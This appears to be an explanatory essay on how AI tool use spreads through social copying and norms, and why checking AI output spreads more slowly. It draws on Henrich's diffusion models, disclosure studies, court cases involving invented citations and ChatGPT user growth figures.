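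Payoff bias is plausible at Microsoft because colleagues who used the agents got more code accepted. Murphy-Hill and colleagues predicted how many pull requests early adopters would have completed without the tools, based on the output of engineers who never used them. The adopters completed about 24% more than predicted (95% credible interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The paper doesn't test for payoff bias, which would require checking whether engineers were more likely to follow colleagues whose output had risen than colleagues whose output had not.

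The association with managers is at best suggestive evidence of prestige bias, because managers have authority as well as respect. A better test would be whether engineers copied an admired colleague who had no power over them.

The Microsoft results can't show whether people have a conformist bias, because the highest category of exposure started at 25% and so combined teams where 30% of people used the tool with teams where 90% did. The experiment with parents covered levels above and below 50%, but the $1.83 is an average over the whole range. A conformist response would appear as an especially large rise between 40% and 60%. Even that could reflect fear of being left behind rather than a belief that the majority knows best.

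The studies of uptake also measure whether people use the tools, not whether they check the output. In Microsoft's records, an engineer who reads every line the agent writes looks the same as one who accepts its code unread. The rise in completed pull requests doesn't show whether engineers checked the code either, and skipping reviews could even add to that rise. Michaela Greiler, who researches code review, warned in LeadDev of engineers who approve AI-generated code after only a cursory look.

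Nizamani and Nizamani (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, followed 96 computing students through six assignments, some done alone and some in teams. The share who used language models fell by 42.7 percentage points when students moved from individual work to their first team assignment, then partly recovered. Students also checked the output less carefully in teams. The team assignments were projects rather than homework, so the type of work may explain part of the difference. Some students may also have left the prompting and checking to a teammate.

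## Does checking spread as easily as use?

Checking probably spreads less easily than use, because people can see what an AI system produces for a colleague but seldom see the colleague check it. At the office-equipment firm, everyone notices when a man who used to spend an hour on a letter finishes one in five minutes with the AI system. If he then spends ten minutes comparing its figures with the price list, his colleagues see him at his desk but can't tell that he is checking the letter.

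### The benefit of a check is an error that never happens

Everett Rogers (not the anthropologist behind Rogers' paradox) studied how new practices spread. He thought people adopt a practice faster when they can easily see its results, which he called observability. In *Diffusion of Innovations* he also described preventive innovations, such as vaccination, which people adopt now to make an unwanted event less likely later. These tend to spread slowly because the reward comes late, if at all, and nobody can point to the illness that a particular vaccination prevented.

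Someone who checks AI output sometimes catches an error and sees that the check was worthwhile, but her colleagues don't know unless she tells them. Suppose two clerks each send 50 quotations, the assistant gets 2% of quotations wrong, and customers complain about half of the wrong ones they receive. One clerk checks everything and gets no complaints. The other checks nothing and still has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of getting no complaints. If each check takes two minutes, he also finishes 100 minutes earlier, so a newcomer is more likely to copy him.

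Surgeons in the nineteenth century took up anaesthesia much faster than antisepsis. A Boston dentist demonstrated ether in public in October 1846, and surgeons across Europe were using it within months. Joseph Lister published his method of killing germs in wounds with carbolic acid in 1867, but it took about a generation to become routine. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who drew this comparison in *Slow Ideas* (2013), pointed out that pain was obvious to everyone, whereas an infection appeared only after the operation. Ether also made the surgeon's work easier, while carbolic acid burned his hands.

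Visibility was only one of several differences. Lister's method rested on a germ theory that many doctors rejected, and it was laborious and easy to do badly. Most office workers already accept that chatbots make mistakes, so they don't need to be persuaded of a new theory before they will check. But few offices count the errors in their letters, whereas a hospital could count its deaths.

### What a visible check would show

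People sometimes recommend things they don't believe in. In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that learners protect themselves by looking for actions that would be against the interests of someone who didn't hold the belief, which he called credibility-enhancing displays. For example, a person who says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe is more convincing after eating one.

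Relying on AI is often a display of this kind. If a senior salesman sends his biggest customer a quotation written by the assistant without reading it first, his colleagues can infer that he trusts the assistant, because he would lose a lot if the quotation were wrong. The opposite belief, that the assistant needs watching, mostly reaches newcomers as advice. If the manager who gives that advice sends her own AI-drafted letters without reading them, newcomers have good reason to ignore it.

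A colleague's advice to check the assistant's work would be more credible if he checked it in front of the newcomer, because someone who thought the assistant never made mistakes would not spend ten minutes with the price list. She would also learn how to check by seeing which figures he compares and what he does when they differ. She would learn much less from a tick in a box marked "checked", because anyone can tick it without checking. A note of the page where he found each price would be harder to fake.

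Henrich developed the theory mainly to explain religious rituals and sacrifices, so applying it to quotations is an extrapolation.

### Hidden use hides the checks too

People can't show that they check AI output without admitting that they use AI, and the admission may harm their reputation. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Compared with people who imagined using a conventional tool at work, those who imagined using an AI tool expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell their managers and colleagues about it. Other participants read about employees who got help from AI, from another source or from nobody, and did judge the AI users to be lazier and less competent.

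The penalty depended on the evaluator and the task. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used AI tended to prefer such a candidate. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the task. The experiments compared people who used AI with people who didn't, but did not vary whether users checked its output. Visibly checking the output might reduce the penalty, because evaluators mainly suspect AI users of laziness and checking takes effort.

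Academic authors disclose very little about their use of AI. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, cite a review of more than 2,000 medical-education articles, of which only 2.5% disclosed any use of AI, and a 2024 survey of 816 researchers, 81% of whom said they used it. The figures cover different people, and publishers don't usually require authors to disclose help with language alone, so the gap doesn't show how many researchers conceal their use. But disclosures typically just name the tool and accept responsibility for the text, so a doctoral student who read all of them would learn almost nothing about how to check AI output.

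Some authors may be willing to disclose more of their AI use but unable to remember it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had written partly with AI often misremembered a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. They built a form that asks authors about their uses of AI one question at a time. The 31 authors who tried it produced more complete statements with the form than without it, and were no less comfortable with the statements.

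Members of a group can misjudge each other's opinions when they can't see what the others do. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members privately hold a view but believe that most of the others don't. Suppose eight of ten employees think everyone should check quotations, and each would do so if she believed that most of her colleagues agreed. Because they never see each other check, each assumes that hardly anyone else cares, and all eight skip the check. If they knew each other's views, the conditions for a social norm in Bicchieri's sense would be met.

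Nondisclosure of AI use can sustain itself in the same way. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) suggest that writers are less likely to disclose AI use when few others do, because they conclude that disclosure is unnecessary. Fang and Lee base this on earlier research into social norms and have not yet measured how strong the effect is compared with stigma, penalties or the chance of detection.

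### Giving credit to AI in open-source software

Open-source developers publish each change to their code, called a commit, with a short note describing it, so it is possible to watch a norm for disclosing AI use form. For *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) collected 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 across 7,393 GitHub projects, mostly by searching the notes for the names of AI tools. The study counted a note as explicit credit if it said, for example, that Copilot had generated the code, and only as a mention if it was about adding support for Copilot.

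| Period | Commits with explicit credit to AI |
|---|---|
| **First half of 2024** | 0–2% |
| **July 2025** | 6% |
| **September 2025** | 59% |
| **November 2025** | About 40% |

The rise that Kraishan interprets as a rapid change in norms may be largely a change in tools. Over the whole period, 80.5% of the commits associated with Claude explicitly credited it, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude's rate showed no clear trend, and Copilot's rose only from zero to 7.4%. If Claude users give credit 75% of the time and everyone else 7%, the overall rate reaches 40% once Claude accounts for just under half of the commits, even if no developer changes their habits. Claude Code also adds a line crediting Claude to the commits it writes unless the user turns this off, so many of the developers who gave credit may never have decided to.

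The sample can't show how many developers use AI without disclosing it, because most commits were selected for naming a tool. The paper also describes the sample inconsistently. Its stated rule was to include only projects with at least 100 stars (a kind of public bookmark), but 93% of the commits in its table come from projects with fewer.

There is slight evidence that disclosure prompts other people to check, which would make it matter more for the spread of checking. Among the commits that Kraishan could link to a discussion, those that explicitly credited an AI tool drew 3.7 comments on average, compared with 3.1 for those that only mentioned one. About 38% of the comments on credited commits contained a question, compared with 31% on the others. The number of formal code reviews did not differ significantly, so colleagues may have been curious about the AI's part in the work without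 examining the code more closely.

### What freelancers tell their clients

Freelancers and clients usually have no shared employer to set rules for them. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed 41 freelancers and then surveyed 100 freelancers and 145 clients. About 26% of the clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only about 9% of the freelancers said they would. In the interviews, 16 of the 41 freelancers said they told clients only if the clients asked, which was the most common practice.

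Most of the freelancers kept quiet about using AI because they thought it was so common that raising the subject would be awkward, like discussing with a boss which program to use for email, and not because they feared a bad reaction. They also overestimated how well clients could recognise AI use. Nearly two-thirds believed that clients could recognise AI-assisted work most of the time, while clients rated their own confidence in doing so at 3.1 out of 5. Some freelancers interpreted a client's silence, a short deadline or a low fee as permission to use AI.

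Freelancers may also think clients are stricter about AI than they are. About 66% of freelancers believed they were allowed to use AI for their work, while 78% of clients said they would permit it. The gap would fit with pluralistic ignorance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.083).

Nine of the 41 freelancers interviewed offered reassurances when they disclosed their AI use, for example that they had checked the accuracy themselves. A client who hears this learns that careful freelancers check AI output. But a freelancer who hadn't checked could say the same thing.

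Written policies did not remove the confusion. Hwang and colleagues showed clients' policies to another 100 freelancers and found that a ban on AI could make disclosure less likely. Clients expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often reasoned that this would only prove their misconduct. Under policies that allowed AI for some tasks, most clients considered disclosure unnecessary, while about half of the freelancers thought they had to disclose their use without being asked. Freelancers who had previously worked under explicit AI policies interpreted the new ones more accurately.

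### Checking where everyone can read it

Anyone on an online forum can read a message that checks an AI's answer, so checking ought to spread more easily there than in an office. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) analysed 337 threads from China's largest forum for lymphoma patients and their carers. In each thread, someone had brought up AI, most often after using it to find or interpret medical information. Other members responded at least partly to what the poster wanted in 81.6% of the threads, but in 73.3% they did not comment on the AI. Even when posters asked for help weighing conflicting sources, which usually included an AI's answer, members did not comment on the AI in 71% of those threads.

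Members still addressed the medical question. A frightened patient needs to know whether a test result is dangerous more than whether the chatbot is reliable. They also quickly corrected some errors that were easy to look up. When a carer repeated a chatbot's claim that patients could now get an expensive drug reimbursed, one member searched for the announcement and couldn't find it, and another confirmed that patients still paid the full price.

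But readers can come away with no lesson about AI, or with the wrong one. In one thread, a member calmed a patient by suggesting that the AI had misread a dangerously low laboratory value. The uploaded report did contain an abnormal value, and He found no sign of a misreading. In another thread, an AI contradicted a patient's doctor about a treatment. Experienced members worked out which form of the treatment was safe, and other clinicians later acted in line with the AI's advice, but nobody credited the AI.

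One researcher did this study, using a language model to classify the threads and then reviewing the classifications. No second person classified the threads independently, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

On more popular platforms, a claim may reach many people before anyone asks for evidence. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied two Reddit communities devoted to AI agents in January and early February 2026. One community mostly speculated about agents, while the other mostly discussed how to install and repair them. The study counted a comment as verification if it contained a link or certain words and phrases, such as "source", "proof" or "I checked". It defined popular threads as the top quarter by score, which depends on readers' votes.

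| | Threads with any verification | Median delay, if any | A quarter took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speculative, popular** | 33.0% | 4.2 hours | 16.8 hours |
| **Speculative, other** | 16.1% | 20 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| **Practical, popular** | 54.2% | Almost none | 4 hours |
| **Practical, other** | 35.1% | Almost none | 5 minutes |

Popular threads were more likely to contain verification, although the paper's abstract emphasises that verification in them was delayed or absent. The longer delays may be partly a by-product of popularity. Popular threads go on attracting comments, so someone can still post a link the next morning, long after a thread that lasted half an hour has ended.

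Including the threads that nobody verified makes the difference much smaller. In the speculative community, about 9% of popular threads had some verification within an hour, compared with 12% of the others. Within six hours, the figures were 19% for popular threads and 14% for the others. A thread there needed a score of only 6 to count as popular, so the pattern may not hold for posts that reach millions of people. In both groups, most people who read a thread in its first hour would have seen nobody ask for evidence.

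Visible reactions can also misrepresent what a community thinks. In early 2026, the developers of the social network Bluesky released Attie, an AI tool that helps users design their feeds. It soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network, and journalists said this was because Bluesky's users opposed AI. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Bluesky and Mastodon, decentralised networks on which users and independent operators share control. They asked about seven uses of AI, from correcting the grammar of a post to choosing what appears in a feed.

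The interviewees' judgements of AI depended on the technology, on how a platform introduced it and on what people did with it, and the same person could accept one use and reject another. A newcomer who sees that thousands of people have blocked an AI account can't see these conditions, and may learn a cruder norm than the members hold. The interviews were about which uses of AI are acceptable, but a norm about when to check would probably be at least as hard to infer from a block.

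### Do penalties make people check?

Courts can show whether penalties spread checking where the example of others does not. Lawyers have long had a duty to read the cases they cite, judges publicly punish those who don't, and a lawyer with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a case exists. In 2023, the New York case of Mata v. Avianca made headlines because lawyers had cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison hoped the story would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

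Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions worldwide that find or imply that a party relied on material invented by AI. The totals below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and a blog post by the company Vaquill AI.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
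|---|---|---|
| **9 June 2025** | 149 | – |
| **16 December 2025** | 690 | 2.8 |
| **4 June 2026** | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| **10 October 2026** | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew faster and faster during 2025. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that by December Charlotin was finding five or six cases a day. The average has stayed at about five since then. The latest total includes 1,492 cases in the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than the 526 for all of 2025.

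These numbers don't reveal whether lawyers check more or less than they used to, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The number of cases is roughly

filings drafted with AI × share with a false citation in the draft × share of those that nobody corrects × share of those that a court notices and writes about.

Suppose AI-assisted filings rose from 100,000 to 400,000 a year while the share of false citations that nobody corrected fell from 20% to 10%. If nothing else changed, the number of uncorrected false citations would double, even though people were catching a larger share of them.

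Judges and opposing lawyers may also be looking harder for false citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, since better detection should also have revealed more cases from 2023 and 2024. But few people have any reason to recheck the citations in a closed case. The levelling off in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect better habits, judges no longer writing about every false citation, or a limit on how many cases one man can add to the list each day.

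An analysis by the company LawDistrict, which Legal Reader summarises, found that 60% of the American cases of false citations involved people representing themselves. They have no senior colleague to copy, may never have heard of the earlier penalties, and may not have access to a legal database. If the same proportion holds for the first half of 2026, lawyers account for at most about 230 of the 574 cases. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so nearly all of them could still be checking nearly every citation.

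Some lawyers keep filing false citations after a direct warning. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case, in which the plaintiff's brief opposing sanctions itself contained invented cases.

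The trademark lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. People can learn that they should check without learning what counts as a check. Some may not even realise that there is AI output to check. According to Social Science Space (2025), the tools identified in such cases include Grammarly, which many people use only to correct their writing.

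A penalty also deters only those who think they might incur it. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to look up 60 citations, at $300 an hour, or $1,500. If the penalty is $38,877.59, the work is worthwhile if the lawyer thinks the chance of being punished for skipping it is more than 3.9%. A lawyer who has never noticed an invented case may put the chance much lower, especially when using a specialised legal research tool. Yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

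Judge Failla wrote that her court did not oppose using AI for legal research and writing, and objected only to the lawyer's refusal to verify the results. This norm differs from the one in the experiments by Reif and colleagues, where people lost others' respect simply for using AI. A lawyer who expects a penalty only for failing to check has less reason to hide using AI, and can talk openly about how to check its output.

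UNC Law Library reports that at least one American state now goes further and requires court filings to include a signed statement that the authorities they cite exist. Signing takes only a moment, but a false statement could bring a penalty, so signing is riskier for a lawyer who hasn't checked than for one who has. In Henrich's theory, that difference in risk makes a display credible. A junior lawyer can then see that her seniors vouch for their citations, although she still has to ask how they looked them up.

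## What determines how fast a new practice spreads?

A practice that people work out for themselves usually spreads fastest at the start. One that they copy from each other starts slowly, because at first there is hardly anyone to copy, and then speeds up. Henrich, in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), used this difference to argue that most changes in human behaviour come from copying. Other researchers have since shown that the shape of an adoption curve is not enough to tell whether people copied a practice or worked it out themselves. His equations still help to explain why some useful practices spread in months and others never do.

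### Learning alone

In Henrich's model of individual learning, everyone compares a new practice with the old one in each round and gets a single noisy measurement, X, of how much better the new one is. His example is a farmer who sows a small patch with a new variety of wheat and compares the yields. X varies around an average μ with a standard deviation of 1. A person adopts the new practice if X is above a threshold of evidence, d, and rejects it if X is below −d. If X is in between, the result is inconclusive and the person carries on as before.

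Let P₁ be the probability of a result good enough to adopt the practice, L the probability of an inconclusive result, and q the share of people who have the practice now. The share in the next round is

q′ = P₁ + Lq.

If μ is 0.5 and d is 1, P₁ is about 0.31 and L about 0.62. Starting from nobody, the share rises to 31%, then 50%, then 62%. Each gain is 0.62 times the one before. Growth slows from the first round whatever the values of μ and d, a pattern Henrich calls an R-curve. The share never gets above P₁/(1 − L), or about 82%, because in every round about 7% of people get a misleading result and go back to the old practice. People who demand more evidence make fewer such mistakes but take longer to adopt the practice. If d is 1.6, only 14% adopt it in the first round, but the maximum share rises to 88%.

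### Copying

In the simplest version of Henrich's copying model, each person meets one other person per round and may take over what that person does:

q′ = q + Bq(1 − q).

The product q(1 − q) is the chance that someone without the practice meets someone who has it. B ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much such meetings favour the new practice, either because it is appealing or because successful or respected people have it. The table compares the two models, with B set to 0.5 and the copying model starting with 1% of people having the practice.

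| Round | Learning alone | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 1% |
| **3** | 62% | 3% |
| **6** | 77% | 11% |
| **9** | 81% | 30% |
| **12** | 82% | 66% |
| **15** | 82% | 92% |
| **18** | 82% | 99% |

When people copy a practice from each other, its spread follows an S-curve. The practice spreads slowly at first because few people have it, fastest when about half do, and slowly again when almost everyone has it.

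Henrich noted that most of the curves in more than 3,000 published studies of how innovations spread were S-shaped. One exception that fits his argument comes from doctors with few ties to other doctors. They took up the antibiotic tetracycline along an R-curve, as expected of people with hardly anyone to copy.

People both learn from their own trials and copy others. When Henrich combined the models and let people use each method equally often, an S-curve appeared only if B was larger than 1 − L. With L at 0.62, B has to be above 0.38. Even with B at 0.5, growth would peak when only about 12% of people had the practice, so the slow start would be hard to see. If people's own evidence were inconclusive 90% of the time (L = 0.9), any B above 0.1 would produce an S-curve. B should vary a great deal between practices, yet S-curves appear almost everywhere. Henrich therefore concluded that L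 is usually large, which means that people's own trials seldom settle the question and they copy others instead.

In the models that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe in *The cultural evolution of technology*, evolution favours learners who trust their own observations only when these are clear. Where clear observations are rare, most learners copy others, even if their own observations point the other way. Someone who checks a fifth of an AI assistant's quotations and spots half the errors in them is in much the same position, with little clear evidence of how reliable the assistant is.

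### Why a useful practice may never take off

Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of the farmers in two Iowa communities, and only six more to reach 99%. The simple copying model has no such long start. Henrich explained it by adding a conformist bias, which holds a practice back while it is rare and helps it once it is common. B then becomes

B = b(1 − a) + a(2q − 1),

where b is the practice's appeal apart from its popularity, and a is the weight people give to popularity.

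Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.25 and that two practices differ only in their appeal. The table shows B for each of them.

| Share who already do it | More appealing (b = 0.5) | Less appealing (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| **10%** | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| **20%** | 0.23 | 0 |
| **30%** | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| **50%** | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| **90%** | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The more appealing practice spreads from any starting point, but it takes 23 rounds to get from 1% to 20% and only 12 more to reach 99%. Without the conformist bias, it would pass 20% in eight rounds. The less appealing practice shrinks whenever fewer than 20% of people have it, although everybody would be better off copying it if b reflects a real benefit. In general, B changes from negative to positive at

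q = 1/2 − b(1 − a)/(2a).

If this comes out below zero, there is no threshold.

Governments and other organisations have long acted as if such thresholds existed, sometimes paying people to adopt a new practice only until it reaches a critical share, often put at 20–30%. Henrich notes that this often works, though not always. But the formula leaves out individual learning. If people's own trials give clear results often enough, a useful practice spreads without payments, even if no one uses it at first.

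### What an S-curve proves

An adoption curve can be S-shaped without any copying if people differ in income or need and conditions change. Suppose people value an AI subscription at $20 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $5, and the price starts at $30 and falls by $5 a year. If everyone buys once the price drops to what the subscription is worth to them, about 2% of people subscribe in the first year, and the total rises to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% over the next four years.

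Announcements from a central source can also produce an S-curve. If a company's emails persuade 10% of the remaining non-users every month, adoption follows an R-curve, with the most new users in the first month and fewer each month after. But if the campaign grows, persuading 1% of the remaining non-users in the first month, 2% in the second and so on, the number of new users per 100 employees rises from one in the first month to about six in the tenth, and then falls.

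*The effect of task structure on diffusion dynamics* (Hoppitt and colleagues, 2010) found that an S-curve can also arise when wariness fades with time or when a task has several steps. Before an employee uses a coding agent regularly, she may need to get access, install it, learn to word a request and find a suitable job for it. If each step takes a month on average and everyone works alone, 2% will have finished all four after one month, 14% after two, 35% after three and 57% after four. The curve goes back to an R if one step takes far longer than the others, or if people keep having to start again.

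In Henrich's model of individual learning, differences in how readily people adopt a practice do not produce an S-curve. He tested this because many researchers thought that S-curves arose from a few people being adventurous, most average and some slow. He divided his learners into five types, from innovators, who need little evidence, to laggards, who need a lot. If undecided people copy someone at random, the equation keeps its old form, with the averages of P₁ and L replacing the single values, so the curve is still an R. If they stick to their own habits, the curve changes slightly but does not become an S. The most adventurous people adopt in the first rounds, which makes the start even faster. Hoppitt and colleagues agreed that differences in learning speed alone have little effect on the curve's shape when a task has only one step.

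But this reply works only if conditions stay the same while the practice spreads. Henrich's learners face the same odds in every round, whereas AI tools get better and cheaper each year, which gives more people a reason of their own to start. He also conceded that other models of individual learning can produce S-curves, but objected that they need special assumptions about how people differ. A few S-curves may even come from luck, since random copying can spread a practice to everyone in a small group. His collection of studies also has a gap because, as he pointed out in a different context, researchers mostly study innovations that succeeded, so a practice that three people tried and dropped rarely leaves a curve.

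Kandler and Steele concluded that the adoption curves of modern technologies may fit either explanation, and proposed a model that combines them. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2009) was more hopeful. He showed that contagion, social pressure and learning from other people's results each leave a characteristic "footprint" on the curve, even if people differ. But he also warned that analysing the curve is no substitute for good data on individuals.

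### Following the practice from person to person

If people copy, a practice should move along the ties between them. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Network-based diffusion analysis*, built a test on this idea. It needs a map of who spends time with whom and the date when each individual started. In its copying model, the probability that someone starts in the next step is

1 − e^(−τs),

where s is the total strength of her ties to those who already have the practice, and τ is how readily it passes along a tie. With τ at 0.2 and ties of strength 1, an employee with one colleague who uses a tool has an 18% chance of starting, and one with three such colleagues has a 45% chance. The rival model gives everyone the same chance regardless of ties. The test asks which of the two makes the observed dates more probable.

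Franz and Nunn tested network-based diffusion analysis, which checks whether a behaviour spreads along social ties, on 160,000 simulated histories. Half were produced by copying and half by individual learning. The social ties came from records of which of eight Japanese macaques fed together. Franz and Nunn compared the results with those from a method based on the shape of the adoption curve. In some cases, neither copying nor individual learning was clearly the better explanation.

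| | Curve shape | Network test |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying, identified correctly** | 66% | 84% |
| **Copying, mistaken for individual learning** | 26% | 3% |
| **Individual learning, identified correctly** | 58% | 80% |
| **Individual learning, mistaken for copying** | 30% | 6% |

The curve was most often misleading when the first macaque to have the practice belonged to a close-knit group of three. The practice spread quickly within the group and then slowly beyond it, which looked like an R-curve. The network test had an advantage here because its own two models had generated the data and it was given every tie, whereas real records are messier.

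Hoppitt and colleagues found that the version that uses dates can also give false signs of copying when a task has several steps, because the chance of finishing rises over time even if nobody copies. A version that uses only the order in which people start is safer, provided that any such rise affects everyone equally. For example, releasing a better AI model to all staff on the same day would make everyone start sooner but would not put close colleagues next to each other in the order.

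Nightingale, Boogert and colleagues (2015) note that social scientists have used similar models to study people. The Microsoft study of coding agents took a similar approach. Like that study, the network test can't rule out homophily by itself.

### How often people can copy, and from how many

A round in Henrich's model can last a day, a month or a generation. If people compare themselves with a colleague every week, a practice that spreads from 1% to 99% of people in 18 rounds takes about four months. If they do so only once in their lives, as adolescents choosing whom to follow, it takes 450 years, assuming 25 years per generation. If children copy only their parents, the shares don't change until they also copy people outside the family.

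The speed also depends on how many adopters someone has to see before joining in. Young distinguishes contagion, in which one contact is enough, from a social threshold, in which people wait until enough others have adopted. The sociologist Damon Centola uses the term "complex contagion" when a practice needs several contacts to spread. People may want several examples before they take up something that is risky, takes effort or might make them look foolish.

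The table shows the chance that an employee with five close colleagues has enough users among them, assuming users are scattered at random across the company.

| Colleagues she needs to see | 10% of staff use it | 30% of staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 41% | 83% |
| **Two** | 8% | 47% |
| **Three** | 1% | 16% |

While a practice is rare, a worker who needs to see two examples before adopting it is four-fifths less likely to adopt it than if she needed only one. The need for a second example also changes which connections help. News of a tool can spread by simple contagion, where one friend in another department is enough to pass it on. If she needs two examples, two users in her own team help more than ten users scattered across ten departments. Once she adopts the practice, she can be one of the two examples for the next person in the team.

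Conformity and complex contagion both help explain why a practice clusters in particular places. Henrich cites a study of Korean villages where the government promoted several methods of contraception equally. Different villages settled on different methods, creating "pill villages", "IUD villages" and "vasectomy villages". He argued that if people had only weighed the advantages and disadvantages, either the best method would have won everywhere or every village would have had a mix.

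### How large a stubborn minority has to be

A few people who refuse to follow an established practice can sometimes overturn it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many it takes. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired group members looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know how large the group was.

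Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates, who kept using a new name whatever the others did. There were five pairs of groups, and in each pair one group had a larger minority of confederates than the other.

| Confederates' share of the group | Groups | Other players using the new name at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 25%** | 5 | 6% on average |
| **25% to 31%** | 5 | 72% to 100% |

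The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In one of the pairs, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which players remember their last 12 or so partners and pick the name that would have matched most of them. Suppose only the confederates use the new name. If they make up 15% of the group, the chance that at least seven of a player's last 12 partners used it is about 0.07%. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, about 20 times as high. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so slow but steady switching can become rapid. In large simulated groups, the tipping point was 24.3%. It was lower when players had shorter memories and slightly higher when they were attached to the old name, but it stayed well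 below half.

The experiment used only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier theories put the critical share anywhere from 10% to 40%. The experiment also tested a convention in Bicchieri's sense, and participants lost money immediately when their choices didn't match, whereas an employee who skips a check usually saves time. According to Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* (2018), minorities outside the laboratory may also fail because they have too little contact with the majority, another committed minority is promoting a different change, or people actively resist them.

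### What this predicts for checking AI

None of the studies in this section observed people checking AI, so what follows are predictions.

Checking should spread quickly, without needing a threshold number of earlier adopters, where people's own trials give clear answers. A programmer who runs the tests on an agent's code finds out within minutes whether the check was worth making, and doesn't need to see anyone else do it. With price quotations or medical advice, careful and careless users have much the same experience for weeks, so checking should depend on copying and have a long, slow start.

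Use should also spread faster than checking by more than the difference in their appeal suggests. If using the assistant is the more appealing practice in the table above and checking its work is the less appealing one, use takes four rounds to go from 25% of staff to half, while checking takes 18. At one round a month, checking would take a year and a half, during which the leading AI model would change about ten times at the pace Epoch AI has recorded. Only advice that still applies after the model changes, such as looking up every citation, could spread in that time.

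Temporary support should work only if it lasts long enough. If checking spreads unaided once 20% of staff do it, an employer who stops paying for checking time at 15% should see the habit fade, while one who stops at 30% should see it keep growing. If employees need to see two or three colleagues check before they start, training five people in one team should also achieve more than training one person in each of five teams. The result would be clusters like the Korean villages, with teams that check everything working next to teams that check nothing.

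In an office of 20, five people who always check AI output where others can see them might change what the rest do. The number needed is probably higher, since checking takes effort and using a new name for a face does not. A handful of people who openly send everything unread could likewise end the habit of checking if most of the staff check only because their colleagues do, and the time saved by not checking would make this easier.

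## How fast has AI use spread, and has checking kept pace?

ChatGPT had about twelve times as many weekly users in late 2026 as in late 2023. It is much harder to say whether checking has kept pace, because the large surveys that track AI measure whether people use it but not what they do with the output.

Keeping pace could mean that the share of AI outputs left unchecked stays the same, or that the number of unchecked outputs does. Suppose people left 40% of outputs unchecked in 2023 and the number of outputs has since grown twelvefold. If they still leave 40% unchecked, checking has grown as fast as use, but there are twelve times as many unchecked outputs. To stop that number from growing, people would have had to cut the unchecked share to about 3%. Neither calculation shows how much checking would be enough, because better models need less of it.

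### ChatGPT's weekly users

*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome, collects the user numbers that OpenAI has announced over the years. The last column is calculated from these numbers.

| Date | Weekly users | Average monthly increase since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2023** | 100 million | – |
| **December 2024** | 300 million | 15 million |
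| **October 2025** | 800 million | 50 million |
| **February 2026** | Over 900 million | 25 million |
| **End of August 2026** | Over 1 billion | 17 million |
| **September–October 2026** | 1.2 billion | About 100 million |

According to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said at an event in New York on 2 November that ChatGPT had gained 200 million weekly users in two months.

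Growth was slower before that. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT was nearing a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, partly because many users disliked the GPT-5 model and competition had increased. These changes in the pace of growth don't fit a simple S-curve or R-curve. OpenAI rounds its figures and chooses when to announce them, so they are a poor guide to the curve's exact shape.

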